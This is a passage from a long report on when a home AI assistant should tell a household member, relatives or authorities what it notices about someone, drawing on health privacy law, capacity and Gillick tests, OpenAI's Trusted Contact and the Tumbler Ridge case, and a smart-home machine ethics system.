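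Many American states have since passed "Tarasoff laws". These typically require some combination of an explicit threat, an imminent risk of serious physical harm and a clearly identifiable victim, according to a summary quoted in Zenor's *If You See Something, Say Something* (*Denver Law Review*, 2021). Ben's daughter is identifiable and the risk to her may be imminent, but Ben has threatened nobody. The laws address people who mean to hurt someone, and a drunk father taking his child home usually has no such intent.

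The US health privacy rule fits him better because it doesn't depend on intent. Section 164.512(j) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree* lets a health provider disclose information without consent if it believes in good faith that this is needed to prevent or reduce a danger to someone's health or safety, or to the public's, that is both serious and imminent. The provider must also believe in good faith that the recipient, who may be the target, is reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat. The health department's explanation of the rule, *Does HIPAA permit a provider to disclose PHI about a patient*, adds that recipients can include the police or family members and that the threat may be to the patient alone.

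That rule includes severity, timing and prevention but sets no minimum probability. It presumes that a provider acted in good faith if the belief rested on the provider's own knowledge or on a credible report from someone who appeared to know. A finding that is 49 percent likely to be true hardly counts as knowledge. The rule permits disclosure but doesn't require it, and it applies to health providers and insurers, not to the maker of an ordinary kitchen speaker.

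British guidance is more cautious when only the patient is in danger, since doctors should usually accept a patient's refusal to let them share information. An endnote to the GMC's confidentiality guidance allows that, in very exceptional circumstances, disclosure might be justified to prevent a serious crime such as murder or serious assault, even if only the patient is at risk. The doctor would need clear evidence of an imminent risk of serious harm and no less intrusive way to prevent it. The endnote calls this an uncertain area of law and recommends independent legal advice where practicable. Its examples are crimes, so it offers little support for telling Ana that Ben is ruining his own liver.

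Despite this difference, the two systems would probably treat Ben the same way in all three cases. When he is unconscious, he can't exercise the right to refuse that the British guidance protects. When he has the keys, other people are in danger. Months of damage to his own health would not meet the American requirement that the danger be imminent.

### Should a home assistant have to call the authorities?

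Most people in the United States have no legal duty to report wrongdoing or to help someone in danger. Zenor starts from this when he asks whether an AI in the home should have such a duty, and heavy drinking is one of his examples. Some groups do have a legal duty to report, such as doctors and teachers who suspect child abuse, and about a third of the states require everyone to report such abuse. An AI that a health-care facility supplied as a counsellor could have the same duty as a human counsellor. A commercial assistant would generally have none, though its maker might create one through its terms of service or be sued for negligence.

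One argument for going further is that an assistant is present when nobody else is, and people may blame it more than they would blame a friend for missing the signs. Zenor considers "permissive reporting" laws, which would protect companies from liability when an assistant reports. He thinks a home AI should have to report evidence of abuse, and he suggests that companies tell customers about any other reporting and make it optional. He also thinks reporting private violence would not necessarily invade anyone's privacy, partly because people who bring the AI into their homes accept the risk.

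That last argument works for Ana but not for Ben, who didn't invite anything. An opt-in has the same weakness, because Ana could turn on reporting about everyone else in the house without their agreement.

A stronger objection to a duty to report is that it can bring in the police. If an assistant's report suggests that someone is being hurt, officers may be able to enter without a warrant and use any drugs they see in plain view as evidence, so an addiction that needed a doctor can become a criminal case. Zenor adds that police often lack the training to calm someone who is depressed or intoxicated, and that a false report may have consequences nobody can reverse. People who know the assistant may report them may also stop talking openly at home. He concludes that the law should preserve the privacy of the home even for people who need help, and that letting an AI report without the user's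 consent would be a major cultural change.

Zenor's objections apply mainly to reports to the authorities, and warning Ana in the hall doesn't bring police into the home. A maker can therefore reject a general duty to call the police and still allow its assistant to tell the nearest person who can help, or the emergency services if nobody else is available. Zenor himself suggests warning possible victims before reporting anything, though in a violent home that warning has its own risks.

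### Asking the wearer first

Smartwatches already use a version of this sequence when someone falls. When the watch senses a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and displays a message. The wearer can ask for help or dismiss the alert. If the wearer doesn't respond and stays still for about a minute, the watch calls emergency services and can then message contacts the wearer chose beforehand.

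This design works because it doesn't depend on why the person fell. It alerts the ambulance service that someone is down and where, without mentioning whether the wearer has been drinking. An assistant could do the same if Ben were on the kitchen floor. The method is less useful when he is drunk and has the car keys, because his saying he's fine would show that he is conscious but not that he can drive.

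### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering a slower design called Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults who use its chatbot, ChatGPT. It deals only with self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it works as follows.

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the role.
2. If automated monitoring picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to begin the conversation.
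3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a brief notice by email, text message or in the app. It gives the general reason and encourages the contact to check in. It includes a link to advice on difficult conversations but no details or transcripts of the chat.

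The contact is what this report calls a nominated contact, so the user has agreed to this kind of notice in general but not to the particular one. The user can remove the contact at any time, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether doing so during the review would stop the notice. That determines how much control the user still has once the review has begun.

Human review should catch some mistakes, but a review that takes an hour is too slow for a man who has stopped breathing or is backing out of the drive. The reviewers are also strangers, so letting them listen to recordings from Ana's kitchen would itself disclose the finding outside the home, before anyone had decided that the danger justified it. Everybody in the home would need to know about the review in advance.

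OpenAI published its description as the feature launched, so it contains no evidence on whether contacts respond well or whether the notices prevent harm. The company accepts that a notice may not always reflect exactly what someone is going through. A month before the launch, the OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) listed privacy breaches, misuse of sensitive data and failure to alert in critical situations as possible harms, all of which could also happen in Ana's house.

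### A threshold that failed

OpenAI treats threats to other people differently from suicide risk. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that, under the policy OpenAI described in 2025, ChatGPT directed suicidal users to professional help, and the company did not contact the police about them. Human reviewers examined apparent plans to hurt someone else, and the company might tell the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, reported that the announcement made many people angry about surveillance, though months later the company faced the opposite complaint.

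In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Human reviewers then considered whether to refer it to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI then discovered that she had been using a second account.

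Lawsuits by teachers, students and a principal allege that OpenAI's internal safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders vetoed this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). An OpenAI executive denied that the people making such decisions fail to put safety first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. DW reported that the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

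OpenAI had already started to loosen its criteria. O'Leary explained that the criteria now allow for users who may pose an imminent risk even though they never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still reserves police notification for an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the company still requires an imminent risk but has changed what counts as evidence of one.

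The requirement itself may have been part of the problem. The attack came eight months after the flag, so it may well not have been imminent in June 2025. Waiting makes sense only if someone will still be watching when the danger gets closer, and after the ban, OpenAI could no longer watch the account it had flagged. An assistant that decides to wait and see about Ben has a similar problem if he can unplug it.

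However, we know about this case because it ended in a massacre. To set a threshold from it, we would also need to know how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Edelson PC, reports that OpenAI argued for restraint because police arriving unannounced could distress a young person. The lawyers have an interest in the case, but the concern is real, and Zenor had raised much the same point about the home.

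The litigation now tests whether a developer has any duty to warn. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI asked a federal court in California in November 2026 to dismiss 41 lawsuits, arguing that a therapist's duty to protect third parties doesn't apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also pointed out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On 3 December the judge ordered the chat logs made public with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), but that ruling didn't address the duty to warn.

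A court could reject the comparison with therapists and still leave companies free to report. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that the privacy policy in force outside the US and EU in June 2025 already let OpenAI share personal data with authorities to protect the public. OpenAI was permitted but not obliged to do so, and the American health privacy rule treats doctors the same way.

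### Losing control but still hearing first

In Trusted Contact, the user can no longer approve each message but is still told before the contact is. The health privacy rule gives patients a weaker protection when a provider reports abuse. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a provider who reports that an adult patient may be a victim of abuse must promptly inform the patient that the report "has been or will be made", unless doing so would put the patient at risk of serious harm. The patient therefore has a right to be told, though not necessarily before the report is made.

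Hearing first can help a person even when they can't stop the disclosure. Ben might explain that the slurring came from a dental injection, and the assistant could then drop the matter. If the finding is true, he might tell Ana, his wife, before the assistant does. He would also know exactly what she had been told. For this to work, the assistant has to be honest that it has already decided. It could say, "I'm going to ask Ana to come down, because you've been drinking and you have the keys." Asking "Is it all right if I tell Ana?" would be dishonest if a refusal would change nothing.

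In the hall, this message takes a few seconds, and Ana can hear hers immediately afterwards. If Ben is likely to hurry out to the car when he hears it, the assistant should alert Ana at the same moment. If he is unconscious, he can only learn afterwards whom the assistant called. If he is violent, warning him may put someone else in danger, so the assistant has to give up telling him first as well as letting him decide. Outside such cases, acting without Ben's agreement does not justify hiding it from him.

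### Slow harm and a deadline

Suppose the assistant spoke to Ben in spring, he refused to tell Ana, and he is still drinking heavily in autumn. If he is harming only himself, the assistant should respect his refusal. He is a competent adult, the assistant can keep offering help, and telling Ana might not make him drink less.

The decision is harder when a father endangers his children gradually. Suppose the assistant has evidence that he was drunk on several evenings while he was the only adult looking after his six-year-old. Nothing terrible happened, and on any given day it probably won't. A test that requires imminent danger might therefore never allow the assistant to tell anyone else, even though the risk accumulates.

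Suppose the drinking creates a 1 percent chance each week that one of the children will be seriously injured. The chance of a year without such an injury is 0.99^52, or about 59 percent. Suppose also that the weekly risk falls to 0.5 percent once Ana knows, because she can arrange for someone else to be at home.

| When Ana hears | Chance of a serious injury within a year |
|---|---|
| Never | 41% |
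| After eight weeks | 26% |
| Immediately | 23% |

An eight-week deadline adds about three percentage points to the risk compared with telling Ana immediately, but it gives Ben time to get help or tell her himself. If he does either, the assistant may never need to override him. The deadline also serves the same purpose as requiring the danger to be imminent. Imminence matters because it leaves no time for gentler measures, and by the end of eight weeks the assistant has tried them.

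The figures support a deadline only if telling Ana helps. Suppose half the people in Ben's position respond to the warning by drinking somewhere the assistant can't hear them, with the children in the car, and their weekly risk rises to 1.5 percent. The yearly chance of injury with the deadline, averaged over both halves, is then about 39 percent, hardly better than never telling. Nobody has measured how people respond to such a warning. If the assistant does tell Ana, it should also point her to CRAFT.

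Unlike contract referral, this deadline applies without Ben's agreement, so it needs stricter limits. It should apply only to serious harm to someone else, and only if the assistant has evidence of particular incidents rather than a general impression that he drinks too much. The household should have known about the deadline before the drinking began. As with any message to Ana outside an emergency, Ben's own admissions shouldn't count towards it. When the eight weeks start, the assistant should tell him what it noticed, what would make it drop the deadline and what it will otherwise tell Ana. It should restart the count if he arranges for another adult to be there in the evenings and keeps to that, even if he hasn't stopped drinking.

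Under these limits, the assistant still wouldn't tell Ana some of what she would most like to know. Ben may be spending their savings on wine and ruining every evening, and she may feel that eight months of this is worse than one dangerous drive. But she can already see the money going, and she is there for the evenings. The assistant should tell her about the risk to a child while she is out, because she can't see that herself.

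## What if the person cannot understand or act on the message?

The person-first rule works only if the person concerned can understand a message and decide what to do about it. Ben can't do that at one in the morning after two bottles of wine, and his mother may eventually lose the ability altogether. If a maker carelessly drafts the exception for people who lack decision-making capacity, anyone who sounds confused will lose the right to be told first.

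### How English law tests capacity

Section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, sets out the four abilities that make up decision-making capacity: understanding, retaining and weighing the relevant information, and communicating a choice. A person who lacks any one of them is unable to make the decision. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because someone who can follow a simple explanation, perhaps with pictures, counts as understanding, and someone who can retain the information only briefly may still be able to decide.

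The test applies to one decision at one time. Someone who can make simpler decisions may be unable to decide whether to move into a care home, according to *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind. Ben's mother might be able to decide whether Ana should hear about her tablets but not whether to sell her flat.

The GMC tells doctors to presume that every adult patient has capacity, and not to conclude that a patient lacks it merely because of age, a diagnosis, odd behaviour or a decision the doctor disagrees with. An unwise choice can still be a reason to look more closely. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) advises doctors to consider a formal assessment when a patient refuses a clearly beneficial treatment. The patient can pass that assessment and still refuse, because she has to show only that she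 reasoned about the facts.

### Ben tonight

Suppose the assistant has been waiting to speak to Ben alone, and at 12:40 he comes into the kitchen by himself, drunk. If the assistant told him that he has been drinking more, he would probably understand, but he may be too drunk to think through the implications. He might tell the assistant to wake Ana and confess everything, or never to mention the subject again. The assistant shouldn't act on either answer without asking him again when he is sober.

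He may also forget the conversation. The law requires him to retain the information only long enough to decide, but if he has forgotten the message by breakfast, he won't know what the assistant noticed. Waiting solves both problems and usually means a delay of a few hours. The GMC similarly asks doctors to consider whether a loss of capacity is temporary and, if so, whether the decision can reasonably wait.

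Once Ben is sober, the assistant should take his answer seriously even if he is dependent on alcohol, because addiction alone doesn't show that he lacks the capacity to decide. In *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people*, 35 of 52 patients had the capacity to consent to research.

If Ben falls, hits his head on the counter and insists he is fine, the assistant should tell Ana about the fall without waiting until morning. The GMC tells doctors to pass relevant information promptly to whoever is providing care in a medical emergency. They should also explain to a patient who regains capacity how they shared his information, if they did so in a way he would not reasonably expect. Few people have a clear idea of what a kitchen speaker will pass on, so an assistant should always give this explanation. It might tell Ben the next morning, "At 12:40 I told Ana that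 you had fallen and hit your head. I didn't tell her anything else." Ben needs the second sentence to know that he can still decide whether Ana hears about the previous six weeks.

### When forgetfulness is the finding

Ben's mother asks for the date every morning, and this week she has also left her pill dispenser, which is linked to the assistant, shut on three days. If the assistant treated these lapses as proof that she couldn't handle being told about them, it would tell Ben or Ana instead. The person-first rule would then never apply to findings about memory, because any such finding would trigger the exception.

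Forgetting the date is poor evidence that someone can't make a decision. According to *Capacity Determination and Advance Care Planning*, a patient with mild cognitive impairment may need repeated reminders of what a conversation is about and still concentrate long enough to understand the risks and benefits. She may know the month but not the day of the week. *Managing Cognitive Decline Through a Social Robot–Based Intervention* adds that the disease affects memory and orientation early but may leave judgement and planning intact at first. An assistant mostly notices lapses of memory and orientation, which are the early losses that reveal least about capacity.

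Several studies have measured how many people keep their decision-making capacity. *Let Us Talk Money*, a review, describes a Hong Kong study in which psychiatrists used the English criteria for capacity to judge whether people could manage everyday finances. Cox, Salazar and colleagues (2025), in *Drug Trial Decision‐Making Among Patients with Mild Cognitive Impairment*, assessed capacity to consent to a hypothetical drug trial. Kim, Karlawish and colleagues (2011), in *Preservation of the Capacity to Appoint a Proxy Decision Maker*, asked each participant with Alzheimer's disease about two hypothetical trials, one of a drug and a riskier one of brain surgery.

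| People | Decision | Share with capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 92 with mild cognitive impairment, Hong Kong | Everyday finances, such as paying bills | 95% |
| 90 with mild Alzheimer's, Hong Kong | Everyday finances, such as paying bills | 53% |
| 65 with mild cognitive impairment | Joining a drug trial | 62% |
| 188 with Alzheimer's | Joining a drug trial | About 44% |
| The same 188 | Joining a trial of brain surgery | About 16% |

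The last two rows cover the same patients, so they show how much capacity depends on the decision. Capacity can also differ widely among people with similar diagnoses. In *Medical decision-making capacity in patients with mild cognitive impairment*, Okonkwo, Griffith and colleagues (2007) tested 60 patients with that condition, and SOAR's *Research Highlights* reports that some of them did well on even the strictest standard of consent.

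For a rough estimate, suppose the assistant flags 100 older women for memory problems and half the flags are right, so 50 of the women have mild cognitive impairment. At the rate Cox and colleagues found, 19 of those 50 would be unable to consent to a drug trial. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums and Zembrzuska, 2011) gives a rate of 2.8 percent for healthy older people, which adds about one of the other 50 and brings the total to 20 in 100. For paying bills, the Hong Kong rates give only about 4 in 100. The question for Ben's mother is whether she would like Ana to help with her tablets, which is surely easier than weighing up an experimental drug. If the assistant bypassed her, it would most likely bypass someone who could have answered.

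Her confusion may also have a treatable cause. Barstow and colleagues list infections, side effects of medicines and delirium among the reversible causes of incapacity, and they want doctors to check first for barriers such as poor hearing. Waiting is therefore riskier for her than for Ben, who will sober up without help. If she has become confused over two days because of an infection, she needs a doctor today. The assistant should tell her so and, if she can't understand, tell someone who can take her.

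### Who hears about dementia first?

Families have often heard about a dementia diagnosis before the patient, and some patients have never heard it from a doctor. Relatives who ask doctors to withhold the diagnosis usually want to spare the patient distress. But most people, including most of those who already have mild dementia, tell researchers they would want to know. Once a family has agreed to keep quiet, the patient has no easy way to find out what the family knows.

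A person may want to know something without wanting to decide alone. In the study by Cox and colleagues, 66 percent of the patients expected to decide about the trial jointly with the partner who would accompany them, usually a spouse. Another 28 percent would have decided for themselves after hearing the partner's opinion. However, both people expected a joint decision in only half of the pairs, and overall their answers agreed little more than chance would predict. So an assistant can't find out how Ben's mother likes to make decisions by asking him.

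The AI also has no diagnosis to give her. It can tell her that the dispenser stayed shut on three mornings and suggest that she mention it to her doctor, without mentioning dementia.

### Helping her to understand

For people with mild impairment, research summarised by SOAR suggests repeating key points, using simple language and asking targeted questions. A smart speaker could do all of this: "Your tablets for Monday, Tuesday and Thursday are still in the box. Your doctor would want to know. Shall I help you ring, or would you like Ana to?" It could then ask the person what they have decided, to check that they understood.

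There is little evidence for more elaborate help. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* (Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 patients to 30 people without dementia. The patients scored slightly lower on understanding (5.08 points out of 6, against 5.50) and did not differ significantly in appreciating their situation, reasoning about it or expressing a choice. Half the patients also saw a brain scan, a diagram and the medicine's box, which brought no significant improvement. With about 15 patients in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Vossberg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which explaining things again aloud was associated with better understanding, which is encouraging for a device that talks.

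Even with this help, she may make a good decision on Tuesday and forget the conversation by Wednesday. The assistant therefore has to record what she decided and act on it, because raising the subject again every morning would upset her each time.

### When she can no longer decide

Suppose that six years later she has advanced dementia and can't follow a simple explanation. Under the GMC guidance, a doctor may then share information if doing so is of overall benefit to her. The doctor must make her care the first concern, involve her as far as she wants and is able, and consider what she used to prefer. The doctor may reasonably assume she would want those closest to her to know her general condition, unless she has indicated otherwise. But relatives have no general right to her records or to irrelevant information. In Ana's house, the assistant could report that her mother-in-law hasn't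 eaten lunch since Monday, but it shouldn't repeat what her mother-in-law murmurs at night about a man she nearly married.

The person may still object. A doctor who believes a patient lacks the capacity to refuse should first try to persuade her, and should tell her before sharing anything against her wishes. The person may not understand much of what the assistant says, but it can still tell her, "I'm going to let Ana know you haven't been eating."

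Choosing the recipient is harder when the obvious relative has something to gain. In the United States, according to Barstow and colleagues, a relative usually decides for a patient who has left no applicable instructions and named nobody to decide for them. The typical order is spouse, then adult children. If Ben's mother is a widow and he is her only child, the decision would usually fall to him. Ben is drinking heavily and may inherit her flat. If he learned that she is losing her memory, he could use that to take over her bank account or persuade her to change her will.

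Ana can also have a conflict of interest. If she fills the pill dispenser, the missed tablets may be partly her fault, which gives her a reason to explain them away. The GMC requires doctors to tell a responsible person or authority promptly if a patient who lacks capacity is at risk of neglect, unless doing so would not benefit the patient overall. A carer who may be neglecting the patient is the wrong person to receive that report.

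But a relative's interest doesn't always count against telling him. Medical Protection's *Ask the expert* discusses a son who wants his mother's confidential records, apparently in part to support an application for funding. The test is again whether sharing them would benefit her overall, which it might if the funding paid for her care. Here too a limited message reduces the danger, since Ben can act on "she missed her tablets today" without learning that his mother may no longer be able to manage her money.

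### Choosing someone while well

Ben's mother could avoid much of this by naming a contact now. *Evaluation of the Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy* (Moye, Sabatino and Brendel, 2013) describes appointing a proxy as the most common way for patients to arrange for someone else to make medical decisions if they lose the ability. *Planning ahead for research participation* describes a similar British practice, in which people name a proxy, record their preferences and review them regularly.

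Even after the first signs, a person may still be able to name someone they trust to decide for them, because that is easier than weighing up a treatment. Kim, Karlawish and colleagues report that 40 of the 106 people whom psychiatrists found unable to consent to the drug trial could still appoint someone to decide about research for them. If everyone who could consent to the trial could also appoint a proxy, about 65 percent of the 188 people in the study could have named one.

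A household could ask every adult to choose a contact when it sets up the assistant, and again each year, so that being asked doesn't suggest anything about a person's memory. Each person would also need to know who can already see their data. Cuadra and colleagues interviewed five older people who used voice assistants and found that they didn't know who had access. Wang, Tannou and colleagues warn in *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns* that this kind of uncertainty can let someone harm an older person with cognitive impairment without her knowledge.

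Waiting leaves the person in control, but it is useless if she won't regain the capacity to understand or act on the message. Telling her with whatever support she needs keeps the decision with her for as long as she can make it. After that, a nominated contact can help, but her choice may be out of date if, for example, the person she named has since begun drinking. She should therefore name a second person as well, preferably one who neither inherits from her nor looks after her.

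### Who decides that she can't decide?

An assistant can tell that someone has repeated a question, given a garbled answer or not replied, but it can't observe whether she is weighing the consequences. It could ask the questions doctors use, such as what she thinks will happen if nobody does anything. A sensible answer would be good evidence that she can decide, and should support her right to do so. But the assistant shouldn't take that right away because of a poor answer, which might mean that she misheard, that the assistant used jargon or that she doesn't want a smart speaker to question her.

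Doctors also have trouble judging capacity. Sessums and Zembrzuska found that clinicians recognised only 42 percent of the patients who lacked it. Of the 100 women above, a doctor would identify about 8 of the 20 who couldn't decide about the trial, miss 12 and wrongly judge about 4 of the others incapable. A standard 30-point memory and thinking test helps only when the score is low or high. A score below 20 would raise a woman's probability of incapacity from 20 to about 61 percent, and a score above 24 would lower it to about 3 percent. A score from 20 to 24 would barely change it, leaving it at 18 percent. If a proper test can leave a doctor that unsure, a few weeks of questions about the date can't establish that someone lacks capacity.

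Mind says friends and family can judge a person's capacity for everyday decisions, while harder ones may need a health professional. Barstow and colleagues add that if doubt remains after a full assessment, the doctor should err on the patient's side. An assistant will nearly always be in doubt, so its maker should design it to rarely need to make this judgement. Ben's mother could agree now that the assistant will call her contact if the dispenser stays shut for three days and she hasn't responded to two reminders. The assistant can check both conditions without judging her capacity, and the contact can visit her.

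## When is the person too young to be told first?

Ben's mother may lose the ability to decide for herself, which her grandchildren are still developing. Suppose the assistant notices that Ana and Ben's six-year-old daughter has got up four times a night all week to use the bathroom and run the tap. The cause may be crisps at bedtime, but constant thirst and frequent urination can also be early signs of type 1 diabetes, which can become an emergency within days.

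The arguments for the person-first rule hardly apply to a six-year-old. She can't book a blood test herself, and hearing from a speaker that she might be ill would probably just frighten her. Her parents have a legal duty to look after her, and they can't carry it out if they don't know. She has a claim to control information about herself, but at her age someone else, normally a parent, has to exercise it for her. The assistant should tell one of her parents that evening.

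Ben has the same duty as Ana, whoever set up the account, so by default the assistant should tell both parents what it notices about a young child, or tell whichever of them is at home and sober. If a parent may be the cause of what it noticed, it needs to tell someone else. Part of the rule still applies, since the message is for the child's parents and the assistant shouldn't read it out at breakfast in front of her brother and grandmother.

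### Gillick competence

Her 15-year-old brother can do most of what she can't. He can understand a message, explain a mistake, give something up or see a doctor alone. He can also learn to avoid the speaker. So the reasons for telling the person first apply to him to some degree, though his parents are still responsible for him.

English law has dealt with the same gradual change. In the early 1980s, government guidance allowed doctors, in some circumstances, to give girls under 16 contraception without telling their parents. Victoria Gillick, who had daughters under 16, went to court to stop this, and in 1985 the House of Lords ruled against her three to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. A child who meets this test for a particular decision is called "Gillick competent".

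The test has no fixed age and, like the test for adults, applies to one decision at a time. A boy of 15 might be competent to accept counselling but not to weigh up a risky operation. The main difference is that the law presumes adults have capacity, whereas a child under 16 has to show enough understanding first.

Another judge, Lord Fraser, listed conditions for giving a girl contraceptive advice without her parents' knowledge. One is that the doctor can't persuade her to tell them or to let the doctor tell them. So the doctor speaks to the girl first, encourages her to involve her parents, and keeps the conversation confidential if she won't. The GMC's guidance for doctors is much the same, with an exception for serious harm.

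Doctors offer this confidentiality mainly because they fear that teenagers would otherwise stay away. When researchers ask, many teenagers say they would delay or avoid care for sexual health, drugs or mental health if their parents would find out. Teenagers also tend to be more willing to talk openly and come back when a doctor promises confidentiality. Most of this evidence is about what young people expect to do, and they may exaggerate. It also concerns visits they choose to make, but they don't choose to have a speaker detect how they smell or sound.

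The research on monitoring at home is closer to the son's situation, and its findings are mixed. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which children resisted and evaded monitoring tools and parental controls, and others in which children hid important information because they feared their parents' reaction. They also cite evidence that parents who use such tools well can reduce a child's exposure to inappropriate content. A boy who expects the speaker to report him can smoke in the park instead. It would be worse if he had a frightening reaction to what he had smoked and didn't dare ask the speaker for help.

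### Cannabis in the bedroom

Suppose the assistant detects cannabis smoke in the son's room. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) works through this machine ethics example for a smart home, using an early version of the system that became *The Jiminy Advisor*.

The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply norms in advance, and the system builds arguments by combining these norms with what its sensors detect. For instance, under one legal norm a minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and under another the police should be told of illegal behaviour. When the sensors detect the smoke, these two norms produce an argument for calling the police, which is one of five arguments in the full example.

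| Argument | Source | Claim | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Don't call the police, because the parents should hear of bad behaviour and that is enough | B |
| B | Law | Call the police, because the smoking is illegal | A and C |
| C | Manufacturer | Don't call the police, because a company should protect its customers' privacy | B |
| D | Child | Smoking for a medical purpose isn't illegal | B |
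| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational | D |

The system then looks for the largest sets of arguments that don't conflict with each other and can counter every attack from outside the set. E defeats D, since nothing attacks E. That leaves two sets. One contains B and E and leads to a call to the police. The other contains A, C and E and leaves the matter with the parents.

The system chooses between them by comparing the values that each set serves. Liao and colleagues assumed that legality ranks highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers and health. Under one of their two methods, a set wins if it can match every value in the other set with one that ranks at least as high. B serves legality, which outranks everything the parents and the manufacturer put forward, so the system calls the police. The other method compares only the lowest-ranked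 value in each set, which is health in both, so the sets tie.

The result depends heavily on the assumed ranking. If responsibility, privacy or autonomy ranked above legality, the first method would not involve the police. Liao and colleagues suggest that the user could set the order in a system that isn't safety-critical. In this house the user would probably be Ana, so whether her son gets a criminal record might depend on the ranking she chose when she bought the speaker.

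*The Jiminy Advisor* replaces the ranking of values with rules about whose norms take priority when. Its main example is a smart speaker that has detected signs of a critical danger to society. If pooling the parties' arguments doesn't settle the conflict, the system pools their norms, so one argument can use norms from more than one party. In the example, this makes things worse, because a manufacturer's norm (being registered in Norway counts as doing business there) combines with a legal norm (businesses there must follow European data protection rules) to create a new obligation that conflicts with the manufacturer's wish to collect data without permission.

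The system applies its priority rules only after that. In the example, the law outranks the household if the speaker has detected a critical danger, and the household outranks the law if it hasn't. The speaker has detected one, so it reports the threat despite the household's privacy. A boy smoking in his bedroom is not a critical danger to society, so if the same rule applied to the five cannabis arguments, the parents' argument would defeat the law's, and the house would tell Ana and Ben but not the police. That seems a much better answer, and it requires changing only the rule for settling conflicts, not the family's own norms.

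Both versions have the advantage that the system can show its reasoning. The son could read which argument led to the call and why his own failed. But he contributes only one claim, about medical use, and an observation defeats it without anyone asking him about it. If nothing contradicted that claim, it would defeat the argument for calling the police. He is also the person most likely to know whether the smoke came from him, from a visiting friend or through the window.

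To let the house tell the son first, a maker would have to add that option to the house's three available actions and let him supply a norm of his own, such as "speak to me before you speak to my parents". This wouldn't necessarily conflict with the parents' norm that they should hear of bad behaviour, because the house could satisfy both by telling him first and them later.

### "Orwellian outcomes"

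When the researchers presented the idea at a conference in Hawaii, the press focused on the police. The radio station WNAW's *Scientists Wonder if “Moral A.I.” Systems Will Lead Alexa to Rat You* repeated the Daily Mail's complaint that such devices would put millions of people under "constant surveillance". New Scientist's *AIs could debate whether a smart assistant should snitch on you* (2019) raised the same worry in its headline. Marija Slavkovik, who led the work, replied that avoiding "Orwellian outcomes" requires identifying everyone affected and giving them a say, including on when machines shouldn't be able to listen. She pointed out that only the manufacturer currently decides.

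Her reply addresses who makes the rules. It is a weaker answer to someone who objects to a machine assessing their conduct at all, unless that person's say in the rules includes the right to switch off the microphone.

The New American's *Snitch Switch*, a polemical opinion piece, compared the device to a "second-grade tattletale" and asked whose morality it would follow. Its author thought people who regard morality as relative should not design a moral standard for machines. The difficulty exists even if one rejects his view of morality, because the system reaches different verdicts under different rankings. The piece also relayed a suggestion that the assistant should represent the parents when the user is a minor. That would give the 15-year-old even less say than he has in the worked example.

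In Haynes Boone's *Pierre Grosdidier on Houston Radio* (2019), the privacy lawyer Pierre Grosdidier called it "a long shot" that a device would decide whether to call the police. Companies such as OpenAI now refer some conversations to the police, but human reviewers make the decision. For a teenager, an alert to his parents is much more likely.

### What the families wanted

The families in the study by Wen and colleagues imagined three AI agents: a household manager, a private tutor and a family therapist. They wanted each agent to keep what people told it private from the other two, so that something a boy told the therapist wouldn't reach the tutor just because the same company ran both.

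Several of the teenagers liked the idea of talking to an agent before talking to their parents. One 13-year-old said an AI wouldn't judge him, though he also told his mother that a talking buddy was "stupid". The parents generally welcomed their children talking to an agent first, as long as it didn't replace conversation in the family. One father thought that in the end he and his daughter should be talking to each other and "not through the AI".

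Not every idea involved telling the teenager first. One family proposed alerting the mother if her child used her online shopping account to buy beer. But in Wen and colleagues' own example, a teenager faces hurtful rumours in an online class forum. The household manager notices the messages and encourages him to talk to the therapist agent, without telling his parents.

The researchers' proposal for "conversational consent" mostly concerns what the agents tell each other. In their example, the therapist asks a teenager whether it may share something with the household manager. A separate "duty to disclose" covers parents, and works like this:

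1. The parents set the criteria for what they must hear about, such as talk of self-harm.
2. If something meets the criteria, the therapist explains to the teenager why his parents need to know, and helps him prepare to tell them.
3. If he hasn't told them by the end of an agreed period, the therapist does, and keeps him informed.
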